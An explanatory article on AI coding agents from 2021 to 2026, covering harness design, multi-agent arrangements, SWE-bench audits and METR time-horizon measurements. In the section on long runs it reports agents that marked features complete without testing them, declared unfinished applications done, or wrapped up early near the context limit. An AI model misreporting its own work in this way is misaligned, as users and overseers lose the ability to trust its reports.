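# Multi-agent AI systems for software work and the rise of AI coding ability since 2023

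## From code completion to teams of agents

AI coding tools use a language model to write, change and test software. The first widely used one, GitHub Copilot, appeared in June 2021 and suggested completions for the line or function a programmer was typing. Five years later, several companies offer systems in which a person describes a large piece of work and a group of AI agents divides it up, writes the code and runs the tests. The models improved a great deal in between, and people now hand over much more of the job at once and look at the result much later.

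### Terms

A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, often a word or part of a word. Models split text into tokens differently, so their token counts are not directly comparable, as *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) warns.

The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a language model can take into account at one time. The instructions, the code and everything the model has written so far must all fit within it. Yang and colleagues based their results on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, which had windows of 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, very roughly one or two novels. Llama 3's window of 8,000 tokens was too small for the work. A large program is longer than any of these windows, so a coding tool has to work from a selection of its files.

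A model by itself only produces text. To do something such as open a file or run a command, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to the software around it. This software, called the harness, supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* describes a cycle in which the harness assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. If the reply is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and queries the model again, repeating this until the model replies with a final answer. The harness can also block a call, for instance when a command needs network access that the user has not allowed.

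An agent is a language model running in a loop, in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next action until it stops. An ordinary script can also run a hundred steps unsupervised, but it follows steps that somebody wrote beforehand, while an agent works out its steps as it goes.

The remaining terms come from everyday programming. A repository is a folder that holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. A commit is one entry in that history, consisting of a set of changes and a note on what they do. A branch is a separate line of commits, on which someone can work without disturbing the main version. Merging a branch combines its changes into another branch. Most teams want a second person to review changes before merging them, so the author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the codebase that others can review. A test suite is a collection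 of small programs that run the code and check that it does what it should. If a change breaks something that the tests cover, a test fails.

### What people handed over, 2021 to 2026

**The next line (2021).** GitHub (2021), which hosts much of the world's open-source code, released Copilot as a technical preview with limited places on 29 June 2021. The tool used the programmer's current code to suggest a line or an entire function. It could not run its suggestions, so the programmer read each one, accepted or ignored it, and found out later whether the accepted code worked. Checking each suggestion took little effort because it was so short.

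The model behind Copilot was OpenAI's 2021 Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on far more public source code. OpenAI reused the name in 2025 for an agent, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI — as an Agent* (2025) explained.

**A function or an answer (2023).** The next step was Copilot Chat, a chat window inside the code editor that GitHub (2023) announced in March. It took in the code on the screen and any error messages. A programmer could ask what a block of code was for, request tests for it, or paste in a failure and get a proposed fix. GitHub also claimed that its older completion feature was writing 46% of code and making developers up to 55% faster, though the announcement gives no method for either number.

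The programmer still had to put the model's proposed change in the right place, run the program and come back with the next error. GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023), which set the general release of Copilot Chat for December, gave a commercial reason to go further: developers often write code for only about two hours a day, so a tool that helps with typing does not help with most of their workday. The same announcement previewed Copilot Workspace, due in 2024. It was to start from an issue (a written bug report or request filed with a project), propose a plan that the user could edit, and then build, run and test the change in preparation for a pull request.

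Experiments with less supervision were already public. AutoGPT, an open-source program released in 2023, ran a model in a loop towards a goal the user typed in. MetaGPT and ChatDev, from the same year, assigned job titles from a software company to several instances of a model. These multi-agent designs came early, but the products programmers adopted over the next two years mostly ran one agent at a time.

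On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition presented Devin. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) describes a system with a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside a sandbox, a closed-off computer where mistakes do little harm. A user could give it just a link to a GitHub issue. One of the company's examples was a bug in how SymPy, a Python library for algebra, calculated logarithms. Devin set up the project, reproduced the bug, wrote a fix and tested it.

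SWE-agent, which a Princeton group published two months later, did the same kind of job, but its workings were public. The agent received the text of an issue and a repository. It could search for files by name or content, page through a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run the tests. This gave it access to the whole repository, which earlier tools did not have. It could also check whether its last change had worked, so the programmer no longer had to relay error messages.

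Checking moved to the end of the task. In the Princeton experiment, Yang and colleagues applied the agent's final change to the repository and counted the issue as solved only if every test passed. Wu described Devin as completing tasks "for you to review". Reviewers had many changes to reject, because both systems solved only about one in seven or eight of the real issues their makers tested them on, and Devin's figure comes from Cognition itself.

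On 24 February 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released a limited preview of Claude Code, a tool that ran in the terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Willison (2025) highlighted that day the tool's ability to execute commands as well as read and modify files, which let it change code, run the tests and try again. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* adds that it could commit its work and push it to GitHub, with the user "in the loop at every step". The company reported that in early testing the tool had finished, in one pass, tasks that would take a person 45 minutes or more.

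OpenAI's Codex agent followed on 16 May and involved the user less in the work. It ran each task in a separate cloud sandbox that contained a copy of the repository and, at launch, had no internet access. Tasks usually took between 1 and 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). The user could watch the agent work but could not redirect it during a task. When it finished, Codex committed its changes and cited terminal logs and test results as evidence. The user could then ask for revisions or open a pull request.

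Features were at the upper end of what people handed over that year. OpenAI said its own engineers mostly gave Codex repetitive, well-defined jobs such as renaming things and writing tests, and used it less often to lay out a new feature. Its announcement called it essential for users to review all agent-written code by hand before integrating or running it. Codex gave users a finished change and a file of evidence, whereas they could follow Claude Code's work step by step.

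OpenAI released a desktop Codex app for managing several agents at once on 2 February 2026. *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing competitive pressure over autonomous agents at the time of the release. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* describes a shift from pairing with one agent on small edits to supervising teams of agents on projects that can last hours, days or weeks.

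The prompt for its showpiece, a kart-racing game, was a detailed specification with eight tracks, eight characters, eight items, three-lap races and the strength of a speed boost set to tenths of a second. OpenAI says that Codex built the game from a single initial prompt, using more than 7 million tokens. That is true only in a narrow sense, because further prompts, drawn at random from a list of ten generic ones, then kept Codex working. One of these told it to play the game, find what was missing, add it and test it by playing again, so Codex did much of the checking itself.

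The game shows how long the work on a single request could last, though OpenAI does not present it as the work of many agents. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6* announced agent teams for Claude Code the same month. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, followed in July with a much larger trial. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes groups of agents building SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch, after an earlier group had built a web browser. Lin also describes what goes wrong at 1,000 commits per second. No person can read changes at that rate, so people can only check the specification beforehand or the program's behaviour afterwards.

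A prototype from the Chinese company DeepSeek goes further by acting without a request. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek drops enhanced coding agent with aim to rival Anthropic* (2026) reports that the agent, released on 31 October, monitors developers' group chats and suggests fixes.

This sequence follows the most ambitious tools offered each year, mostly as their makers described them, so it is a poor guide to how a typical programmer worked. The earlier forms also remain in use, and someone who supervises five agents may still accept a suggested line of code the same day.

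### Three meanings of "multi-agent"

By 2026 "multi-agent" covered at least three arrangements, which differ in who coordinates the agents. Claude Code offers all three, and Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* compares them.

The simplest arrangement is one developer with several independent sessions open. Each session is an agent with its own task and context window, and it reports only to the developer, who assigns the tasks and combines the results. The main technical aid is the worktree, a separate working copy of the repository that keeps one agent from editing the files another is using. Claude Code's "agent view" shows all these sessions on one screen and marks those that need an answer.

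Human attention limits how many agents a developer can run at once. Olga Kundzich, the technical head of the software company Moderne, said in LeadDev's *The rise of coding with parallel agents* (2025) that a developer can manage "a couple of parallel sessions at most", because each one needs planning at the start, answers along the way and a review at the end. She spoke in October 2025, before the 2026 tools, but better interfaces do not remove any of those three tasks.

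In the second arrangement, one agent starts helpers, which Anthropic calls subagents. The main agent gives a subagent a side task, and the subagent works in its own context window and returns a summary. Suppose the main agent needs to know where a program reads its settings. Finding out may mean looking through forty files, and if the main agent opened them all, their contents would crowd its context window for the rest of the session. A subagent can read them instead and report the one relevant file. The person may talk to a single agent throughout and hardly notice the others, though there can be many. One Claude Code command splits a large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each in its own worktree.

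The third is an agent team, which manages itself. One session acts as the lead, which splits a project into pieces and assigns them. The other members share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly, whereas Anthropic's subagents report only to the agent that started them. Of the three, this arrangement takes the most coordination off the person but also adds the most new ways to fail. Because Claude Code does not give team members separate worktrees, the project has to be split so that no two members own the same file. A team also costs more because every member is a full session, and Heise's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 4.6 with Agent Teams* points out that Anthropic bills each one separately. Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental in its documentation and leaves them off by default.

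These categories overlap a little. Independent sessions can now pass messages to each other if the user wants them to. Claude Code also has "dynamic workflows", in which a script contains the plan and runs many subagents through it, for example to update 500 files, so neither a person nor a model has to coordinate them from moment to moment. Still, most cases can be classified by who or what coordinates the agents. A multi-agent platform, in the strict sense, runs several agents on one goal and manages their tasks, communication and combined output. A developer running agents in four terminals does not have one, because the developer is managing the agents.

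Researchers often picture yet another arrangement, in which agents have different roles. *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering* (Tang and Runkler, 2026) lists the common roles as orchestrator, programmer, reviewer, tester and information retriever, and includes specialisation among the main advantages of using several agents. Commercial tools need not work this way. In Claude Code, every worker is a Claude session, and two sessions may differ only in their instructions and what they have read so far. A finding that a programmer agent does better with a reviewer agent may be sound but irrelevant to a developer running four unrelated bug fixes at once.

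## How a single coding agent works

An agent runs the same basic loop whether it works alone or in a team. A small bug fix is enough to show every step.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a shop's program exports its customer list as a text file with commas between the columns. The name "Lopez, Ana" contains a comma, so it takes up two columns, and someone asks a coding agent to fix this.

Along with the request, the harness sends the model general instructions, descriptions of the tools and any notes that the developers keep in the repository, usually in a text file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The notes might give the command that runs the tests, or warn against editing a certain folder. A large project can have several such files. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex joins them together, from the top of the project down to the folder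 it is working in.

None of the shop's code is in the conversation yet, so the model's first reply is a tool call that searches the repository for "csv", the usual name for this file format. The harness runs the search and adds the matching lines to the conversation. The model then calls a tool to read the most promising file, which contains a function that joins each customer's details with commas.

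Before editing the function, the agent writes a short script that exports one customer with a comma in the name. Without this script, it would have no way of knowing whether the edit worked. The script produces five columns instead of four, which reproduces the bug.

The model now changes the function to put quotation marks around every field, and the script produces four columns. The model then runs the whole test suite, and one test fails. The error message shows an address with two sets of quotation marks, because another part of the program was already adding them to addresses. The model removes the older code and runs the suite again, and every test passes. It keeps the script as a permanent test, commits the change and opens a pull request. Its next reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends.

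The program that drives all this can be short. Mini-SWE-agent, a research system from Princeton and Stanford, has a core of about 100 lines. It checks whether the run has reached its limit on steps or cost, sends the conversation to the model, runs the command the model returns and adds the output to the conversation. It repeats this until it receives an exit message.

Long conversations are expensive because the harness sends the earlier text again with every call. After 100 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about 5 million. InfoQ (2026) explains how Codex limits the cost with prompt caching, in which the model's provider reuses its earlier computation on the unchanged beginning of the text. A change near the beginning makes the saved computation useless. An early version of Codex had this problem because it listed some of its external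 tools in an inconsistent order.

### The parts of a harness

Barbaste and colleagues compared how eleven systems do these jobs. The systems were the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, six other coding agents, and OpenClaw, a chat assistant that passes coding work to other agents. They read the source code of each, mostly in versions current in July 2026, and compared the loop, the connection to the model, tools, memory, safety, helper agents and extensions. They had examined eight of the systems in April, so they could also see what had changed in three months.

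The comparison gives a good account of how agents are built but little evidence about which design works best, because the researchers did not run the systems on a common set of tasks. They call Claude Code the weakest part of the evidence, since they had to rely on a copy of its source that circulated in March, and Anthropic has changed the product since.

**Finding code.** The systems mostly search for exact text and file names, as a programmer would. None of them uses embeddings to find code, though this is a common way to give a language model access to a large set of documents. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of passages, which lets software look up similar ones. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that this method suits code badly because code changes from minute to minute and an index of embeddings soon goes out of date. That is plausible, but they did not test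 it. Aider, an older open-source agent, goes beyond plain search by mapping the repository's functions and ranking them by relevance to the conversation.

**Editing.** To change a file, the model has to tell the harness exactly where the change goes. Claude Code's tool takes an old passage and a new one, and works only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. If the model gets a space wrong, the edit fails and the tool returns an error. OpenCode tries nine ways of matching, from exact to fairly loose, so an edit can succeed despite small mistakes, but it may change the wrong place. Google's Gemini CLI also loosens the match in stages, and if every stage fails, it has a model repair the edit.

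**Running commands.** An agent uses the shell to run the program and its tests, but shell commands can also delete files or send them elsewhere. Codex uses the isolation features of Linux, macOS and Windows to restrict what a command can reach. It also keeps the project's version-history folder read-only, even when the agent can write to the surrounding folder. OpenHands can run commands in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files. Aider, OpenCode and Pi include no sandbox. According to its documentation, Pi omits one because people could mistake a partial sandbox for real protection.

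**Permission rules.** Before running a command, many harnesses check it against rules that allow it, forbid it or require the user's approval. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, enforces twelve prohibitions even when the user has turned approvals off, including one on wiping the disk. A written instruction is much weaker than such a rule because the model may ignore it. The description of OpenCode's editing tool states that an edit will fail unless the model has read the file first, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this.

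When the conversation nears the limit of the context window, most of the systems have a model write a summary and continue from that. This is usually called compaction. Claude Code starts when about 13,000 tokens of usable space remain, and afterwards reloads up to five files. Gemini CLI starts at half the limit and keeps the most recent 30% of the conversation word for word. Mistral's agent puts the user's earlier messages back next to the summary to preserve the original request. Mini-SWE-agent never summarises, so the whole run has to fit in the context window.

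**Notes on disk.** Notes saved to a file can carry information into the next session, whereas a summary helps within the current one. The systems differ most in who writes these notes. In Codex, a background agent extracts them from past sessions and cleans them up. Gemini CLI also has an agent draft additions, but the user must approve them before they are saved. Hermes writes its own notes but limits the main file to 2,200 characters.

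**Subagents, MCP and skills.** Most harnesses can start subagents, and many support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets an agent use outside programs such as issue trackers and databases. Without MCP, each agent would need custom code for each program. A skill, which is a folder of written instructions for one kind of work, is a simpler way to extend an agent. The harness normally shows the model only the skill's name and a short description, and loads the rest when the model needs it.

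Barbaste and colleagues' counts show how widely some of these designs have spread:

| Design | Systems out of eleven |
|---|---|
| Finds code through embeddings | 0 |
| Runs on a ready-made agent library such as LangChain | 0 |
| Summarises when the conversation reaches a set length | 7 |
| Supports MCP | 8 |
| Can start helper agents | 9 (Pi only through an add-on) |
| Loads skills | 9 |

Because the developers copy each other, the eleven systems are not independent tests of a design, and a design that recurs is not necessarily a good one. For example, Codex copied the names of Claude Code's "hooks", the points at which users can insert their own commands, and Hermes's editing method came from OpenCode, according to comments in Hermes's code.

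A second source-code study, Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), examined thirteen open-source agents and found between 0 and 37 tools in each. The agents were broadly similar in their kinds of tools, edit formats and methods of isolating commands. However, Rombaut counted seven compaction strategies and lists compaction among the open design questions, whereas Barbaste and colleagues see the systems they studied converging on one approach. The samples may explain much of this difference, since Rombaut's contains more research systems and leaves out Claude Code.

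The agents differ most in size. Codex has about 1.1 million lines of code, while mini-SWE-agent has roughly 5,000, including the code around its core. Yet mini-SWE-agent's developers report benchmark results similar to those of much larger systems. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the extra code serves other purposes, such as safety, the user interface and connections to other software.

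### How small errors add up

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that every step succeeds is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If any mistake makes the whole task fail, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 steps, its chance is about 1 in 23,000.

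Now suppose that tests and error messages expose 90% of the mistakes, and that the agent repairs every mistake it finds. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a lasting error:

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

The agent now succeeds about 90% of the time, although it makes mistakes just as often as before. On a task ten times as long, with 1,000 steps, it would have a 37% chance of success. If p is the chance of getting a step right, c the share of mistakes caught and repaired, and n the number of steps, the chance of success is (1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))^n.

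This is why running the tests matters in the bug fix above, and some harnesses require it. When its automatic checks are on, Aider looks for coding errors and failed tests after each edit and returns any problems to the model up to three times. Hermes can reject a final answer if the agent has changed code and has no fresh evidence that the new code works.

The 99% and 90% are round numbers for illustration. The calculation also assumes that a mistake is equally likely at every step, whatever happened earlier. This assumption is rough, and the true figure could be higher or lower than the calculated one.

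Mistakes often come in clusters. Cursor warns in *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) that when an agent works alone on a large task, a slightly wrong assumption can end in a completely wrong solution. For a fixed average error rate, though, clustering makes more runs succeed than the formula gives. If one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, the average reliability is still 99% per step, but 99% of the runs succeed.

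The assumption about repairs is probably too optimistic. Tests miss some kinds of mistakes far more often than one time in ten. If the agent misunderstands the request and then writes its own tests, the tests will contain the same misunderstanding and will nearly always pass. A repair can also break something else, and reliability may fall as the context window fills up.

Many mistakes, however, are harmless. An agent that searches for the wrong word uses up one turn and then tries a different word. The formula helps explain why checks matter more as tasks get longer, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a particular agent will succeed.

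### What goes wrong in long runs

Cursor reports that even the best models often forget the larger purpose of a task, lose track of what they are doing or stop before finishing. The request in the bug fix above was two sentences long. On a larger job, a request like that may be followed by 100,000 tokens of file contents, test output and abandoned attempts after a few hours of work. Most of that text was useful for a few minutes and is now a distraction. A summary removes it but may also drop an important detail, such as a condition the user mentioned at the start.

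Some agents get stuck and repeat themselves. Gemini CLI stops the loop after five identical tool calls, and after three, OpenCode asks the user what to do. Barbaste and colleagues found no such automatic check in Claude Code or Codex.

Anthropic ran into further problems when it had agents build whole applications over several sessions. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* reports that agents tried to write everything at once and ran out of context halfway through. The next session began with half-finished features and no explanation of them, so the agent spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the program to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see several working features and declare the whole application finished. A summary of Anthropic's account, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*,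 adds that agents often marked a feature as complete without trying it from start to finish as a user would.

Anthropic's remedy was to keep the project's state in files. The conference site AI Engineer describes an initial step that turns the request into a list of features, a progress file, a Git repository and a script that starts the program. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests, so an agent in a later session can check what remains without relying on a summary of the earlier conversation. The flags are only as reliable as the tests, and an agent that sets them carelessly will mislead the agent in every later session.

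An agent can also claim success prematurely because its context window is nearly full. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached the context limit, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. The company also warns that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go out of date as models improve, so a fix like this needs retesting with each new model.

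The copy of Claude Code that Barbaste and colleagues read contains an instruction never to claim that all tests pass when the output shows failures. At that time, only the versions for Anthropic's own staff included the instruction.

Cursor has the agent propose a plan and wait for approval before it starts, then has several agents check each other's work. Cursor says that agents in its trial commonly ran for more than a day and produced much larger pull requests than its other agents, with similar merge rates. This is encouraging, but Cursor sells the product and the comparison was not controlled. People may have given the long-running agents different kinds of work, and a merged pull request can still contain mistakes.

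## How coding ability is measured and how fast it has risen

To compare coding agents fairly, researchers test them all on the same benchmark, which is a set of tasks with one rule for marking every result. The best known benchmark for coding agents is SWE-bench, and its history shows why a high score is hard to interpret.

### How a SWE-bench task works

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 tasks from 12 popular open-source Python projects. Each task comes from an issue that the project's developers had already resolved with a pull request, so the project's history contains both the original report and the solution.

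Suppose the comma bug from the last section had appeared in one of these projects. The agent would receive the bug report and the repository as it stood just before the fix, but not the developers' fix or the tests that came with it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two kinds of hidden test. Some fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed, such as a test that exports "Lopez, Ana" and expects four columns. Others pass both before and after the fix and show whether a change has broken something else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

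Using the developers' tests makes scoring easy and consistent. However, the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so an agent that correctly fixes the bug in a different way may fail them.

### The rise in scores

In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. By the following spring, SWE-agent and Devin were each solving about 12% to 14%.

Some of the remaining tasks were unfair, because the issue was vague or a correct fix could fail the tests. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. It released these in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, which *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents as a more reliable measure. When the set was released, GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it. The best models reached 40% to 52% in early 2025, and the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026.

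The jump from 2% to 33% overstates the progress between those dates, because the second figure comes from a set that leaves out many of the unfair tasks. Harnesses also improved along with the models, and a better harness can raise a model's score without any change to the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes its own test runs, significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Still, neither effect comes close to explaining a rise from 2% to 80%.

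SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with longer tasks that are closer to real development work, remained difficult for an even shorter time. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### What the audits found

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and it urged other developers to stop too. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

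The most common fault was a test that required a detail the issue did not mention. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, because the tests crash before they check anything. Other tests covered work outside the description. For one SymPy task, the developers had fixed three bugs in a single pull request. The description given to the agent includes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

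About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. If nobody could solve them fairly, a perfect agent would score about 84%, so a record of 80.9% left very little room to measure further progress.

Some models passed faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for about six percentage points of its score. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that is not in the issue. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around Django 4.1, which could only have come from public material used in training.

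This problem is called contamination. To see how extensive it was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks. The examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

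OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that recommendation in July. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

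A model can score 80.3% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some broken tasks have tests so thin that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers put 9.4% of the benchmark in this group. About 25% has other faults, mainly tests that were too strict or instructions that were incomplete or misleading. To reach 80.3%, models must have passed some of these tasks too, either by guessing what the tests required or by already knowing it.

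### Would maintainers accept the work?

An agent can also pass sound tests with code that nobody would want to keep. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, which are three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

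The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests that AI models had written for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged, and METR did not tell them which changes AI had written.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although all of them had originally been accepted. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

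The models' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below their benchmark scores before this adjustment and still 24 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the benchmark. Some of the rejected changes only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported bug.

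The gap appeared in all three projects, so it is probably not the result of one strict reviewer. METR has less evidence on whether the gap is growing. Acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but that difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best available when they were released.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can normally revise a change after feedback. METR suggests that better instructions might fix many of the rejected changes. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to the models of late 2026. The study does show that an 80% score on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an 80% chance of usable work.

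### Measuring ability in hours

A percentage also gives little information about how difficult the solved tasks were. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete 50% of the time.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come mostly from paid professionals who had about five years' experience on average and had never seen the task before. Someone who already knew the code would often be quicker, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

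Since January 2026 METR has used a set of 228 tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) gives a formula that can be written as:

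success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the success rate is one half), and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, the success rate follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from ten hours to twenty.

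The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% it is:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio is about 11 to 1, which makes β about 0.58. With this value, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about 7 minutes or less, but it would still have a 21% chance of completing a 48-hour task, which is about ten times its 50% horizon.

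The model's success rate falls more gradually with task length than it would if every minute's worth of work carried the same chance of a fatal mistake, which is roughly what the last section's formula assumes. Under that assumption, a 50% chance of finishing a 289-minute task would imply an 80% chance of finishing one of about 93 minutes. The actual figure for an 80% chance is 27 minutes, so some fairly short tasks must be hard for the model and some much longer ones easy.

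The length of a task is only a rough guide to whether a model can do it. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone deciding what to hand over to a model therefore needs to know which kinds of task it is good at.

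### From minutes to hours

The first five rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which recalculated the horizons of earlier models on the larger set of tasks. The last row is a later measurement, and its interval comes from *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data by a small site called Metavert.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
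| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |

Between the fifth and sixth rows, METR corrected a mistake in its software. Until 3 March 2026, the software had penalised steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. The mistake had raised the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally lowered 80% horizons. Metavert gives Claude Opus 4.5 a corrected 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, almost the same as on the original tasks, and a corrected 80% horizon of about 49 minutes, up from 27 minutes, although the model itself did not change. Claude Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 much less at 80% than at 50%, with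 an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The measured growth rate depends heavily on the start date. According to METR, the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. The rate also depends on the tasks used. The older set showed slower growth, with doubling times of 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024.

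As a rough check, the table shows the horizon growing twelvefold in a little under a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, which is a doubling about every 97 days. But Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few tasks that METR had made public. Without the public tasks, its horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes and the doubling time rises by about a quarter, to about four months. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that type of task.

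Two outside analyses disagree about how much to trust the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which the analysis could not test.

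Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions the use of human time as a scale for task difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This affects the 89-day figure in particular, because the best models of early 2024 had horizons of a few minutes and soon passed through this easier range. It casts less doubt on the growth since early 2025, which started from a horizon of about an hour.

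### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Long tasks are expensive to create and to time. METR's January set contains 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR measured how long people took for only five of them and estimated the rest. METR calculates that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

The curve can also give odd results for a model near the top of the scale. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

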